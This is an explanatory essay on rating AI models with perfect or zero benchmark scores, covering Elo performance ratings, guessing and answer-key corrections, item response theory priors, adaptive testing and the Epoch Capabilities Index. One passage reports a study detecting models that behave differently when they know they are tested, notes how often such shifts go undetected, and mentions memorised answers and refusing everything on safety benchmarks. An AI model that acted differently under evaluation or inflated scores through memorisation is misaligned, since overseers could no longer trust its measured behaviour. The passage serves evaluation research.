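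Extreme scores also arise when evaluators rate the tasks instead of the models. *AutoformBench* (2026) asks models to translate advanced mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, solved 281 of the 341 tasks (82%), so its score was neither zero nor perfect. However, all nine models solved 129 of the tasks, and none solved 59. If each attempt is treated as a game between a model and a task, these 188 tasks lost or won every game, so they have no finite difficulty rating on these results.

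Only the remaining 153 tasks separate the models, and GPT-6 Astra solved 152 of them. Its lead over the other models on an ability scale would therefore depend on a single failure, even though a score of 82% looks far from the ceiling.

Partial credit makes perfect and zero scores less common. *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a coding benchmark from November, gives percentage marks and runs each model five times on each task. Of its 699 model-task pairs, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) lists 26 with full credit on every run and 14 with zero on every run, or 6% in total.

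### Limits inside 0% and 100%

Besides the 25% floor that guessing gives a four-option test, a benchmark can have a ceiling below 100%, because a model that always answers correctly loses marks wherever the official answer is wrong. Let c be the score that guessing gives and d the score that perfect knowledge gives. A model that knows a share p of the answers, and guesses the rest, has an expected score of c + (d − c)p. Solving for p and taking the logarithm of its odds gives a corrected logit for a score s:

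ln((s − c)/(d − s)).

The ordinary logit is the special case with c = 0 and d = 1. The table compares it with the general form for a four-option test on which 5% of the official answers are wrong.

| Score | Ordinary logit | Corrected logit |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | −1.27 | none |
| 25% | −1.10 | minus infinity |
| 30% | −0.85 | −2.57 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.57 |
| 94% | 2.75 | 4.23 |
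| 95% | 2.94 | infinity |
| 98% | 3.89 | none |

The correction stretches the scale near both limits. An increase from 90% to 94% adds 96 Elo points under the ordinary logit and 290 under the corrected one. For scores outside the limits, the corrected formula is undefined because it requires the logarithm of a negative number. A model that guesses on all of 100 questions will fall below the lower limit, with fewer than 25 right, about 46% of the time.

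Maximum likelihood doesn't help with a score below chance. The ability that makes 22 out of 100 most probable is the lowest one possible, minus infinity. On a 100-question test with these limits, every score from 0 to 25 and every score from 95 to 100 lacks a finite rating, 32 scores instead of two. (A score of 5 would be too low for bad luck, and would suggest some other problem, such as answers in a format that the grader rejects.)

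Guessing matters much less when models must write out their answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess succeeds about once in a thousand. Benchmarks of any format can also contain wrong official answers. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at 43% for Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% for Tier 4. It rescales scores for both guessing and known errors before calculating its capabilities index.

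Ansari and colleagues found similar problems in physics benchmarks. They asked physicists to review 308 cases, drawn from six benchmarks, that had been counted as model errors. The model was wrong in only 19. In 194 cases the question or its official answer was faulty, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. One grader rejected a rope tension of P/(3√6), which equals the official answer of √6·P/18. For four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which graders had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. Faulty questions are more common in that group, so the 19 in 308 is weak evidence about a model's occasional mistakes.

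One of the six benchmarks was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions. The physicists removed 86 of its 202 questions as faulty, which implies a ceiling of about 57% on the original set. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 47.3% on that set, and dividing by the ceiling gives an estimate of 82% for the valid questions. Its score on the 116 remaining questions was close to that, at 78.7%. The change from 47.3% to 78.7% moves the model's Elo rating from 19 points below the difficulty of the questions to 227 points above it.

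A perfect score on a test with wrong official answers is suspicious. If 5 of 100 official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95. Any rise above that ceiling is evidence of a problem with the test rather than of greater ability. To score 100, a model must give the same five wrong answers, either because it makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the questions or because it saw the official answers during training. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists mislabelled answers and this kind of exposure, known as contamination, among the reasons that benchmark scores misrepresent ability. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, including these two, in 40 of their 60 benchmarks.

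Careful checking can raise a benchmark's ceiling, but it can mean discarding many of the prompts. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 prompt families because of ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and similar faults. In a later check of the remaining families, only 3% of the model answers marked wrong might have been right, so most of the failures on that test are real.

### Why 240 attempts are not 240 games

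Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so evaluators often ask it several times. Eight attempts at each of 30 problems give 240 results. If a model always solves 29 of the problems and never solves the other one, it scores 232 out of 240, or 96.7%, and would still score 96.7% after a thousand more attempts at each. With more attempts, we can better estimate how reliably the model solves these 30 problems, but we still have only 30 observations for predicting how it would do on new ones.

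Real models fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Statisticians describe where with the correlation ρ between two attempts at the same item, which is 0 if the attempts are independent and 1 if they always have the same result. With k attempts at each of m items, the evidence is worth about

mk/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent results. For eight attempts at 30 problems, that is 240 if ρ is 0, 53 if ρ is 0.5, and 30 if ρ is 1.

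In Kelly and colleagues' results, GPT-6.2 Astra fails 2.2% of single attempts and fails four in a row on the same prompt about 2.1% of the time, so when it fails a prompt once, it nearly always fails it again. If its attempts were independent, it would fail four in a row only about once in four million times. These figures imply that ρ is above 0.9, which makes the model's 3,264 attempts worth fewer than 600 independent ones. Kelly and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole families instead of single attempts. Their margin of error is ±1.5 percentage points, three times what the formula for independent attempts would give.

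Different prompts in the same family were much less alike, with a correlation of only 0.09 to 0.20 among the top 12 models, even though they test the same skill in nearly the same way. An evaluator who can run four attempts per question would therefore learn more from writing three variants than from asking the original four times.

We can't estimate ρ from a perfect score. If a model never fails, we can't see whether its failures would have fallen on the same items, so an analyst has to assume a value or borrow one from other models. For a model with 240 successes out of 240, counting 240 games instead of 30 changes the EPR by about 360 Elo points.

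## What would a finite rating say about a model that got everything right?

Ismail has applied his ratings only to sport, so the EPR and CPR values below for AI models are worked examples calculated from his formulas, not published results. The examples treat each benchmark item as one independent game and use his usual EPR threshold of 0.75. Most benchmark items have no Elo difficulty rating, so many of the values show the model's lead over the benchmark in Elo points.

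### Twenty-two models with the same rating

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on samples from 15 older benchmarks, after removing ambiguous questions and correcting wrong answers so that a perfect score was possible. On SingleEq, a set of 100 simple arithmetic word problems, 22 of the 24 models made no errors. Each of the 22 would get an EPR 1,016 points above the difficulty of the questions and a CPR 930 points above it.

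The same 22 models differed widely on 268 high-school mathematics questions. OpenAI's o1, at its high reasoning setting, made one error, and Mistral Small made 62. The table compares these two with GPT-4o mini, which made one error on SingleEq.

| Model | SingleEq score | EPR lead | High-school maths score | EPR lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (high) | 100/100 | 1016 | 267/268 | 971 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99/100 | 798 | 244/268 | 403 |
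| Mistral Small | 100/100 | 1016 | 206/268 | 209 |

Mistral Small would be rated 218 points above GPT-4o mini on SingleEq but 194 points below it on the harder questions. One error in a hundred easy questions is weak evidence about which model is better, but near a perfect score it changes the rating more than 38 extra errors do on the harder test.

Neither rating can separate the 22 models, because both formulas use only the number of items, the number answered correctly and the average difficulty, which are the same for every model with a perfect score on the same test. Knowing each item's difficulty would not help either. On the Elo curve, a model's performance rating is the one at which its expected scores on all the items add up to its actual score, so it doesn't matter which items the model solved.

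In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) rate models on competitive-programming problems of known difficulty. They argue that a model that solves harder problems will get a higher rating than one with the same pass rate on easier problems. This is true if the two models attempted different sets of problems, but the formula gives models with equal pass rates the same rating if they attempted the same set.

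On a single benchmark, the rating only re-expresses accuracy, stretching the distances between models without changing their order. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale, and notes that with only one benchmark, a model's capability would be the logit of its score. A rating can provide more information than accuracy only when it compares results from different tests.

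### Longer tests give higher ratings

For a perfect score on a long test, EPR is close to Ra + 400 · log10(3.48n), where Ra is the average difficulty and n is the number of items. Making the test ten times longer therefore adds about 400 points. CPR rises almost as fast.

| Number of items | EPR lead, all correct | CPR lead, all correct | Ordinary rating lead, one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 614 | 582 | 382 |
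| 30 | 806 | 738 | 585 |
| 100 | 1016 | 930 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 1416 | 1322 | 1200 |

Comparing perfect scores on two different tests means weighing length against difficulty. GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, has 1,319 test questions, and the AIME has 30 much harder ones. Neither benchmark has Elo difficulties, so suppose, for illustration, that the GSM8K questions have a difficulty of 1000 and the AIME problems 1500. A perfect score gives an EPR of about 2465 on GSM8K and about 2306 on the AIME. CPR puts them in the same order, at 2370 and 2238. The easier test gives the higher rating because it has 44 times as many questions. With a difficulty gap of 500 points, 532 easy questions would have been enough to give it the higher EPR.

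That order is reasonable if the Elo curve describes both tests. A model rated 2306 would fail about one GSM8K question in 1,840, so it would have a 49% chance of answering all 1,319 correctly. A model rated 2465 would have an 89% chance of solving all 30 AIME problems. A perfect score would be harder to achieve on GSM8K because it is longer, even though each question is easier.

The long test is also more informative for someone who wants a model to do thousands of simple, similar tasks. If a model answers all 1,319 questions correctly, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such questions is below 0.23%, whereas 30 correct answers out of 30 only show that it is below 9.5%.

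### From easy items to hard ones

The same order misleads someone who wants to know which model can solve harder problems. When Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, leading models had near-perfect scores on GSM8K but solved less than 2% of the new problems. Making GSM8K ten times as long would have added 400 points to the EPR of any model that still answered everything correctly, but it would have given very little information about how that model would do on FrontierMath.

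Extrapolating from easy items works only if a model's chances of success fall with difficulty as the Elo curve predicts. Zheng and colleagues rated ten models separately on several types of contest held by Codeforces, a programming website that rates problems and human contestants on the same scale. If the curve fitted, a model would get about the same rating from easy and hard contests, but the ten models averaged 1422 in the easiest type and 1111 in the contests open to everyone, which mix medium and hard problems. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to harder contests requiring original observations, which models are worse at making. An estimate from the easiest contests alone would have been about 300 points too high for the open ones.

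Chess gives an example of the opposite error. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) played language models against a chess engine at several skill levels. OpenAI's o3, at its low setting, scored 71.9% against an engine rated 750. That score alone implies a rating of about 950, after a small correction for always playing black. Its score of 3.0% against an engine rated 1375 implies about 805. Its rating over all its games was only 758, so it must have scored lower against the weakest engines than the curve predicts. One possible reason is that a model in this test loses if it repeatedly fails to produce a legal move, which can happen against any opponent.

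When a model gets a perfect score, testing it against harder opponents is better than applying a formula. At its medium setting, o3 won all 30 games against a player that chose its moves at random, and EPR would rate it 806 points above that player. Kolasani and colleagues used the random player mainly to decide which models were worth testing against the engine, whose level they could raise as models improved. They didn't try to turn results against the random player into ratings. Game Arena, a project in which language models play one another at chess and other games, also uses engines to relate its ratings to an outside scale. The project's paper, *Game Arena* (2026), warns that this is less reliable for models outside the engines' range, and a model that beat every engine would be outside that range.

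### Easy and hard items in one test

Ismail's formulas use the average difficulty, so they can underrate a perfect score by hundreds of points when a test mixes easy and hard items.

Suppose a model correctly answers five items with a difficulty of 1000 and five with a difficulty of 2000. The average difficulty is 1500, and a score of ten out of ten adds 614 points, so the model's EPR is 2114. If we apply the same threshold to the items separately, the rating is 2492, the level at which the ten chances of success multiply to 0.75. A model with that rating has a 94% chance of answering each hard item correctly and fails an easy one about once in 5,000 attempts, so the hard items almost completely determine the rating.

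Using the average can even lower a model's rating for answering correctly. If the model had taken only the five hard items, its EPR would have been 2491. Answering five easy items as well lowers its EPR to 2114 when the formula uses the average, but raises it by less than a point when calculated item by item. CPR falls from 2500 to 2082. In *Performance Rating Equilibrium*, Ismail warns that averaging can lower a player's rating after a win over a weak opponent, and he uses individual ratings for scores between zero and perfect. But he still uses CPR for perfect and zero scores, where averaging distorts ratings the most.

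The shortcut does much less harm when a score is neither zero nor perfect and the items are similar in difficulty. Zheng and colleagues report that o4-mini-high solved 75% of "two pointers" problems, which had an average difficulty of 1777. The shortcut gives a rating of 1968, compared with their item-by-item rating of 1923. The model solved 37% of "segment tree" problems, which had an average difficulty of 2629. The shortcut gives 2537, compared with their item-by-item rating of 2495. Both methods rate the model much higher on segment tree problems, although its pass rate there was only half as high.

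An item-by-item EPR would therefore be the better choice for benchmarks, provided someone has estimated each item's difficulty. Calculating CPR item by item does not work, because it then has no finite value for a perfect score.

### One answer away from perfection

On a 100-item test, going from 98 to 99 correct answers raises the EPR by 122 points. Going from 99 to 100 raises it by 218, from 798 points above the difficulty to 1,016. The size of this last step depends on the threshold, and would be 65 points with a threshold of 0.5 and 518 with 0.95. CPR's last step is 194 points.

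This step does not shrink as the test gets longer. At the default threshold it is about 216 points for any long test, so on this logarithmic scale one error in 10,000 items lowers the rating about as much as one error in 100.

A single wrong answer in the official key can therefore change the order of the best models. Suppose one of the 100 official answers is wrong. A model that answers every question correctly will score 99 and get a lead of 798. A model that gives the key's wrong answer and gets everything else right will score 100 and get a lead of 1,016, which puts the less accurate model 218 points ahead.

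Such errors are common enough to affect the rating. In a sample of 300 GSM8K questions, Vendrow and colleagues found one with a wrong official answer and 26 that were ambiguous or otherwise faulty. They may have missed others, because they inspected only questions on which at least one model had disagreed with the official answer. If one in 300 official answers is wrong across the whole benchmark, a model that solved all 1,319 questions would be marked wrong on about four. This would reduce its EPR lead from 1,464 to 1,007, even before counting the ambiguous questions.

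Memorized answers would have the opposite effect. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* compared models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on new questions of the same style and difficulty. Accuracy dropped by up to 8%, though many leading models showed little sign of memorization. If a perfect scorer dropped to 92% on new questions, its lead would fall from 1,464 points to 424.

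A margin of error would show readers that the rating is imprecise. Kolasani and colleagues calculate one from how much information each game provides at the estimated rating. For the EPR of a perfect score, their formula gives about ±635 points on any long test, whether it has 100 items or 10,000. For a model that gets half of 100 items right, it gives ±68. The formula assumes equal uncertainty in both directions, so it isn't really suitable for a perfect score, which places no upper limit on ability. But it does show that adding items raises a perfect model's EPR without making it more precise.

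### Models that solve nothing

Everything above applies in reverse to a score of zero. A model that fails every item on a 100-item test gets an EPR 1,016 points below the items' difficulty, and on a 1,000-item test it gets one 1,416 points below. On the mixed test with items at 1000 and 2000, a model that fails everything gets 886 if the calculation uses the average difficulty and 508 if it uses each item's own difficulty. The easy items determine the result here, because even a weak model would be expected to solve some of them.

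Zeros on hard problems can make weak models look strong. Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models, none of which solved any problem in the hardest group, with difficulties above 3000. Suppose this group had 70 problems, each with a difficulty of 3200. All 20 models would then get an EPR of 2246 for the group. That is higher than the 2116 Zheng and colleagues gave the best model across all the problems, and far above the 557 they gave the weakest. EPR gives a model that solves nothing the highest rating at which it would still have a 75% chance of failing every problem. A zero is even more likely at any lower rating, so the EPR can be far too high for a weak model.

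A zero may also have little to do with the ability the test is supposed to measure. More than ten of the models Kolasani and colleagues tested scored 0% against the random player, often because they had trouble following instructions. EPR would place a model that lost all 30 games 806 points below random play. That would make sense as a rating of the whole system's results, but not as a measure of how well the model understands chess.

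### Where the difficulties would come from

Unlike most benchmark items, Codeforces problems have difficulty ratings. After a contest, the site assigns each problem the rating at which a human contestant would have had an even chance of solving it.

Zheng and colleagues, *OpenDeepThink* (2026) and *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) all use these difficulties to calculate what is in effect a performance rating. Each adds a prior, which pulls the rating towards a value chosen in advance and would keep it finite after a perfect score.

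The prior can matter even when the model makes a few errors. *OpenDeepThink* describes a system in which Gemini 3.1 Pro writes 20 programs for each problem, compares them in pairs, improves most of them and submits the best. The system solved 70 of 73 Codeforces problems, for a rating of 3256 and a 95% interval from 3049 to 3655. The researchers bootstrapped the interval from 1,000 random draws of 73 problems, with repeats allowed. About 5% of such draws would include none of the three failures. Only the highest 2.5% of the ratings lie above the interval's upper limit, so that limit almost certainly comes from draws with a perfect score. Such draws have finite ratings only because of the prior, which the researchers centred on 3100.

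Other evaluators compare a model's place in each contest with the places of rated humans. OpenAI researchers did this in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), and *Solvita* (2026) describes a version for AI agents with a separate rating for each contest. As *When Elo Lies* (2026) explains, a contestant's place also depends on speed and wrong attempts, so a model that solves every problem can still finish behind a human and get a finite rating. But this rating partly measures speed. Zheng and colleagues write that some evaluations assume infinitely fast typing, which adds 200 to 300 points.

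Most benchmarks have no rated human contestants, so evaluators would have to estimate difficulty from the models' own results. Ho and colleagues do this for whole benchmarks, but they think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models have done well on them yet. If the estimated difficulty is 200 points too high, EPR and CPR will be 200 points too high as well. The order in the comparison of GSM8K and the AIME would reverse if the AIME problems were only about 160 points harder than assumed.

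### What a finite rating makes possible

EPR and CPR are still much better suited to benchmarks than FIDE's rule, which adds 800 points for a perfect score. On any test with more than 101 items, that rule would rank a perfect model below a model with one error. For example, a score of 999 out of 1,000 earns a lead of 1,200 points. Chess tournaments are too short for this to happen, but many benchmarks are long enough. Both of Ismail's ratings reward longer perfect runs, and on the same test they always rank a perfect score above one with an error.

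A finite value also lets analysts include perfect models in averages and charts, instead of leaving the best models out of the data. Suppose a model gets 90% on one benchmark and 30 out of 30 on another. Its average lead is infinite under the ordinary rating and 594 points under EPR. That average would be 517 at a threshold of 0.5 and 744 at 0.95, so analysts who publish it should state the threshold and show how much the result changes at others.

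Trend lines are also misleading because every perfect score on the same test has the same value. Suppose five successive models solve 15, 24, 29, 30 and 30 problems on a 30-problem test. Their EPR leads are 0, 241, 585, 806 and 806. A chart would show rapid progress that stopped with the fifth model, even if that model improved as much as the fourth did. Ho and colleagues avoid this by linking easier and harder benchmarks through models that have taken both. On their combined scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, even as individual benchmarks became saturated.

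## Do item response theory scores avoid the problem?

Item response theory (IRT) does not avoid infinite scores by itself, because maximum likelihood still gives no finite ability estimate for a perfect or zero score. An IRT program can give a finite ability for a perfect score only if someone has added something to the results, and the choice of what to add can move the score by hundreds of Elo points.

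### Three curves that never reach certainty

The Rasch model, also known as the one-parameter model, gives a test-taker with ability θ this chance of solving an item of difficulty b:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a, a positive number that sets how steeply the chance of success rises around the item's difficulty:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The three-parameter model also adds a floor c, the chance that a very weak test-taker guesses correctly:

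P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

On all three curves, P rises with θ and approaches 1 without reaching it. The chance of answering every item correctly therefore keeps rising with θ and never peaks, like the chance of ten wins in ten games. Discrimination and guessing change only how fast that chance approaches 1. For a test-taker who gets every item wrong, the estimate is minus infinity.

The two-parameter model adds information for scores between the extremes. In the Rasch model, as in the Elo formula, only the number of correct answers matters. In the two-parameter model, each correct answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, so two AI models that both score 90 out of 100 can get different ability estimates if they solved different items. But AI models that score 100 have all solved the same items, so they get the same estimate. None of these statistical models could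 separate the 22 AI models that made no errors on SingleEq.

### Ways to make the score finite

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, usually a bell curve of the abilities that seem plausible before the test, and multiplies it by the probability of the observed answers. The result is the posterior. Some analysts report its peak, the posterior mode, and others its average, the posterior mean. After a perfect score, the probability of the answers levels off at high abilities while the prior keeps falling, so the posterior always has a peak. For n items of equal difficulty, with θ measured from that difficulty and a prior centred on it with standard deviation s, the mode satisfies

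n/(1 + e^θ) = θ/s².

The left side is the expected number of errors at that ability, and the right side is the pull of the prior. A longer test raises the estimate and a narrower prior lowers it.

In the 1980s, Thomas Warm instead multiplied the probability of the answers by the square root of the test information, which measures how precisely a test can locate a given ability. On a Rasch test, the information is the sum of P(1 − P) over the items. It shrinks towards zero when ability is far above the difficulty of every item, so the product peaks at a finite ability, which is Warm's estimate. *Hot on the Trail of Warm* (Bechger and Partchev, 2020) shows that on equally difficult items his estimate is exactly the half-count correction. *On the Finiteness of the Weighted Likelihood Estimator of Ability* (Magis and Verhelst, 2016) proves that his estimate is finite for every pattern of answers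 in all three models above.

Warm aimed to reduce bias. In the abstract of his thesis, *Weighted Likelihood Estimation of ability in item response theory*, he reports that his method is less biased than maximum likelihood and that, in simulations, it did better than both maximum likelihood and the posterior mode on several criteria. He also argued that his weight was not just another prior, because it depends only on the test, whereas a Bayesian who knew that two groups differed in ability would give them different priors. For AI evaluation, this means that a perfect score would earn the same rating whoever built the model.

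Warm's method uses each item's own difficulty, so it avoids the distortion that averaging causes in CPR. In the earlier example of five items at 1000 and five at 2000, a perfect score gets 2417, almost exactly what it would get on the five hard items alone.

Analysts who use the Rasch model often just adjust the score. Winsteps, a Rasch analysis program, by default subtracts 0.3 points from a perfect score and adds 0.3 to a zero before estimating ability. Its help page, *EXTRSCORE= extreme score adjustment for extreme measures = 0.3*, gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the reasonable range and states that there is no "correct" size.

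*Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* (Wright, 1998) lists eight ways to get a finite ability estimate from an extreme score. One is to add an artificial right answer and an artificial wrong answer to everyone's results. Another is to choose the ability at which the extreme score has a probability of 0.5. This is EPR's rule with a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.75, published 25 years before Ismail's paper.

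Wright justifies all eight by assuming that examiners only give people tests they think are suitable, so a perfect scorer is probably only slightly above the test's range. He suggests placing a perfect score at least one logit above the next score down, and asks for "convincing justification" for anything over 1.2 logits. On a long test, EPR's last step is about 1.25 logits, just above his limit. Wright's assumption is reasonable for a school exam but often false for an AI benchmark. Developers keep running old benchmarks on new models, partly for continuity, even when the test is unsuitable, as grade-school arithmetic is for a leading model.

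### Twenty right answers out of twenty

The next table applies these rules to 20 correct answers on 20 items of equal difficulty, with a discrimination of 1 and no guessing. Both priors are centred on the items' difficulty. The last column converts each rating into the chance of failing one more item of the same kind.

| Rule | Elo points above the difficulty | Chance of failing the next item |
|---|---|---|
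| 95% lower confidence limit | 317 | 14% |
| Posterior mode, prior with standard deviation of 1 logit | 370 | 11% |
| Posterior mean, same prior | 385 | 10% |
| Posterior mode, prior twice as wide | 553 | 4.0% |
| Wright's rule with probability 0.5 | 581 | 3.4% |
| Posterior mean, prior twice as wide | 610 | 2.9% |
| Warm's estimate (half-count correction) | 645 | 2.4% |
| CPR | 677 | 2.0% |
| Winsteps' default | 727 | 1.5% |
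| EPR | 736 | 1.4% |
| Maximum likelihood | infinite | 0% |

Each row applies a different rule to the same 20 answers. The lower limit is low because it is a cautious bound, but the finite estimates still range from 370 to 736. The answers are compatible with failure rates of both 11% and 1.4%, which an engineer would treat very differently when deciding whether a model needs supervision.

A prior also changes the scores just below perfect. With the narrower prior, 19 out of 20 gets 315 points instead of the ordinary 512, and the last correct answer adds only 55 points, compared with 224 under EPR. The prior needs no special rule for perfect scores and creates no sudden jump, but it also pulls every other score towards its centre.

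The estimate also depends on where the analyst centres the prior. Many IRT programs centre it on the average test-taker, whose ability may be above or below the difficulty of the items. Moving the centre up by one logit raises the estimate from 370 to 436 for the same answers, so a perfect scorer's rating depends partly on which other models the analyst included.

Two studies that both use a "standard normal" prior may be using different priors in practice. In the two-parameter model, analysts usually measure ability in units of the spread among test-takers, and the discriminations convert those units into logits. If every item has a discrimination of 2, a standard normal prior has the same effect as the wider prior in the table and gives 553 points. Because the discriminations come from other models' results, the width of the prior can contain real information about how much AI models usually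 differ. The perfect scorer's own answers add only that it is probably not among the weaker models.

The differences shrink on long tests, but only for scores that aren't perfect. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) summarizes earlier proofs that maximum likelihood, Warm's estimate, the posterior mode and the posterior mean converge as a test grows. The proofs concern a test-taker of fixed ability, who would eventually make mistakes. If the score stays perfect, the estimates diverge. After 1,000 right answers out of 1,000, the narrower prior gives 911 points and EPR gives 1,416, a gap of 505 points, up from 366.

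*An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) gives an example with 1,000 real test-takers and five items. It measures ability on a scale from 0 to 1, so even maximum likelihood estimates are finite. For the 298 people who got everything right, the posterior mean was 0.67, the posterior mode 0.75 and the maximum likelihood estimate 1.00. An estimate of 1.00 would mean complete mastery, based on five easy questions. The paper recommends reporting the mode with its uncertainty, and flagging maximum likelihood estimates at the ends of the scale instead of treating them as ability levels.

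### Choosing harder items as the test goes on

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use a posterior mode and also make perfect scores less likely by adapting the test to each model. They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each of six benchmarks, using published results from 102 language models. They tested six other language models, each at 61 to 94 stages of training. After each answer, their program updates the ability estimate and picks the unused item with the most information at that ability, a²P(1 − P). This favours items with high discrimination that the model has about an even chance of solving, so a model that keeps succeeding gets harder and harder items.

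An adaptive test needs a rule for extreme scores, because after the first item every test-taker has either a perfect score or a zero. Maximum likelihood would put the ability estimate at plus or minus infinity, where no item provides any information, so the program couldn't choose a second item. With a standard normal prior and an average first item, one right answer raises the estimate by about 70 Elo points, which is enough for the program to select a slightly harder item. The prior usually matters much less by the end of the test.

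Hofmann and colleagues compared three methods: accuracy on randomly chosen items, IRT ability on randomly chosen items, and their full adaptive method.

| Measure | Items | Accuracy, random items | IRT, random items | Adaptive IRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted rank (lower is better) | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Variation between training stages (lower is better) | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
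| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Correlation with training order (higher is better) | 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| | 500 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The first measure is how well a model's score on one benchmark predicts its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. With ten items, the adaptive method halved the error. With 500 items, its advantage over accuracy was small, and nearly all of it came from IRT scoring. The choice of items mattered more for the second measure, since IRT on 500 random items was slightly noisier than plain accuracy.

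The third measure is the most relevant to saturation. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, the accuracy of the model OLMo2-7B stopped rising during the last 30% of its training, while its adaptive score kept improving. The adaptive method also selected fewer questions with wrong official answers. In 100-question tests from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, it selected an average of 0.01 such questions, compared with 0.75 for random selection. This is probably because mislabelled questions tend to have low discrimination.

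These results are good evidence that IRT delays saturation. They don't show which finite value to give a model that solves even the hardest items, because the six test models were relatively small and still in training.

### Perfectly safe, or perfectly unhelpful?

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. "Correct" answers are those the benchmark rewards, such as refusals of harmful requests or truthful answers to questions. Each model's ability score is the posterior mode under a standard normal prior, so a model that passes every item gets a finite score.

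They found that the eight benchmarks don't measure safety as a single property. One factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' abilities, and three explained 77%, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that did well on two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77), which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look dangerous. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first two and a zero on the third. A prior would make all three ability estimates finite, but their average would be a poor measure of how safe the model is.

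About ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate a model's full score on several of the benchmarks, reducing the cost by 97% to 99%. Adaptive selection had less advantage over random selection as tests got longer, and with 50 items random selection was at least as accurate on five of the eight benchmarks.

The researchers also used IRT to look for models that behave differently when they know someone is testing them. A statistic called person-fit flags unlikely answer patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. It detected at least 80% of cases when the researchers told models to be extremely cautious on only some items, but 35% when they told models to be cautious on every item. To detect most of the rest, they needed the model's earlier ability estimate.

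A model with a perfect score has no failures, so its results can't show an unusual pattern of successes and failures. Linacre's *Extreme scores* notes that such scores always have perfect fit and leaves them out of fit calculations. Person-fit statistics therefore can't reveal that a model memorized all the answers or refused every request.

### What the Epoch Capabilities Index does with 100%

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the two-parameter curve to whole benchmarks instead of single items. Each AI model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

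1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports that 264 models have an index value. Epoch AI fixes the index's scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Ho and colleagues fitted the original version by least squares, choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a penalty on large values. A perfect score has very little influence once the predicted score is high. Raising the prediction from 99% to 99.9% reduces the squared error from 0.0001 to 0.000001, and a tiny change on any other benchmark can outweigh that gain. The model's other scores and the penalty therefore determine its estimated capability. For a model with only perfect scores, the penalty alone would keep that estimate finite.

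The current version is Bayesian and reports the posterior mean with a 90% interval. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the prior on capability is flat from −50 to 50 on the scale used for fitting. A prior this wide barely constrains the estimate for a perfect score. If we used it for the 20 right answers in the table above, the posterior mean would be about 4,650 Elo points above the items, roughly halfway between the lowest plausible ability and the prior's upper limit.

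Epoch AI limits the effect of perfect scores on the ECI by clipping every score to the range from 0.001 to 0.999 before fitting, so a perfect score becomes 99.9%. The clipping is needed because the fit assumes that scores vary around the expected score according to a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 but not 0 or 1 themselves.

The fit allows for noise, so it gives a model with a clipped score of 99.9% an expected score below 99.9%. Epoch AI assumes in advance that the noise typically has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points on a benchmark where a model averages 50%. With that much noise, an observed 99.9% is most probable when the expected score is 98.8%, which is 771 points above the benchmark's difficulty on an Elo scale with a slope of 1. Clipping at 99.99% instead would raise this to 854 points, so the choice of limit still matters, though less than it would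 without the noise.

The capability estimated from a perfect score, in ECI points, depends heavily on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI gives the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. If the typical noise applied to both, a perfect score would suggest a capability about 21 points above the difficulty on ARC-AGI and about 55 points above it on WeirdML. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart.

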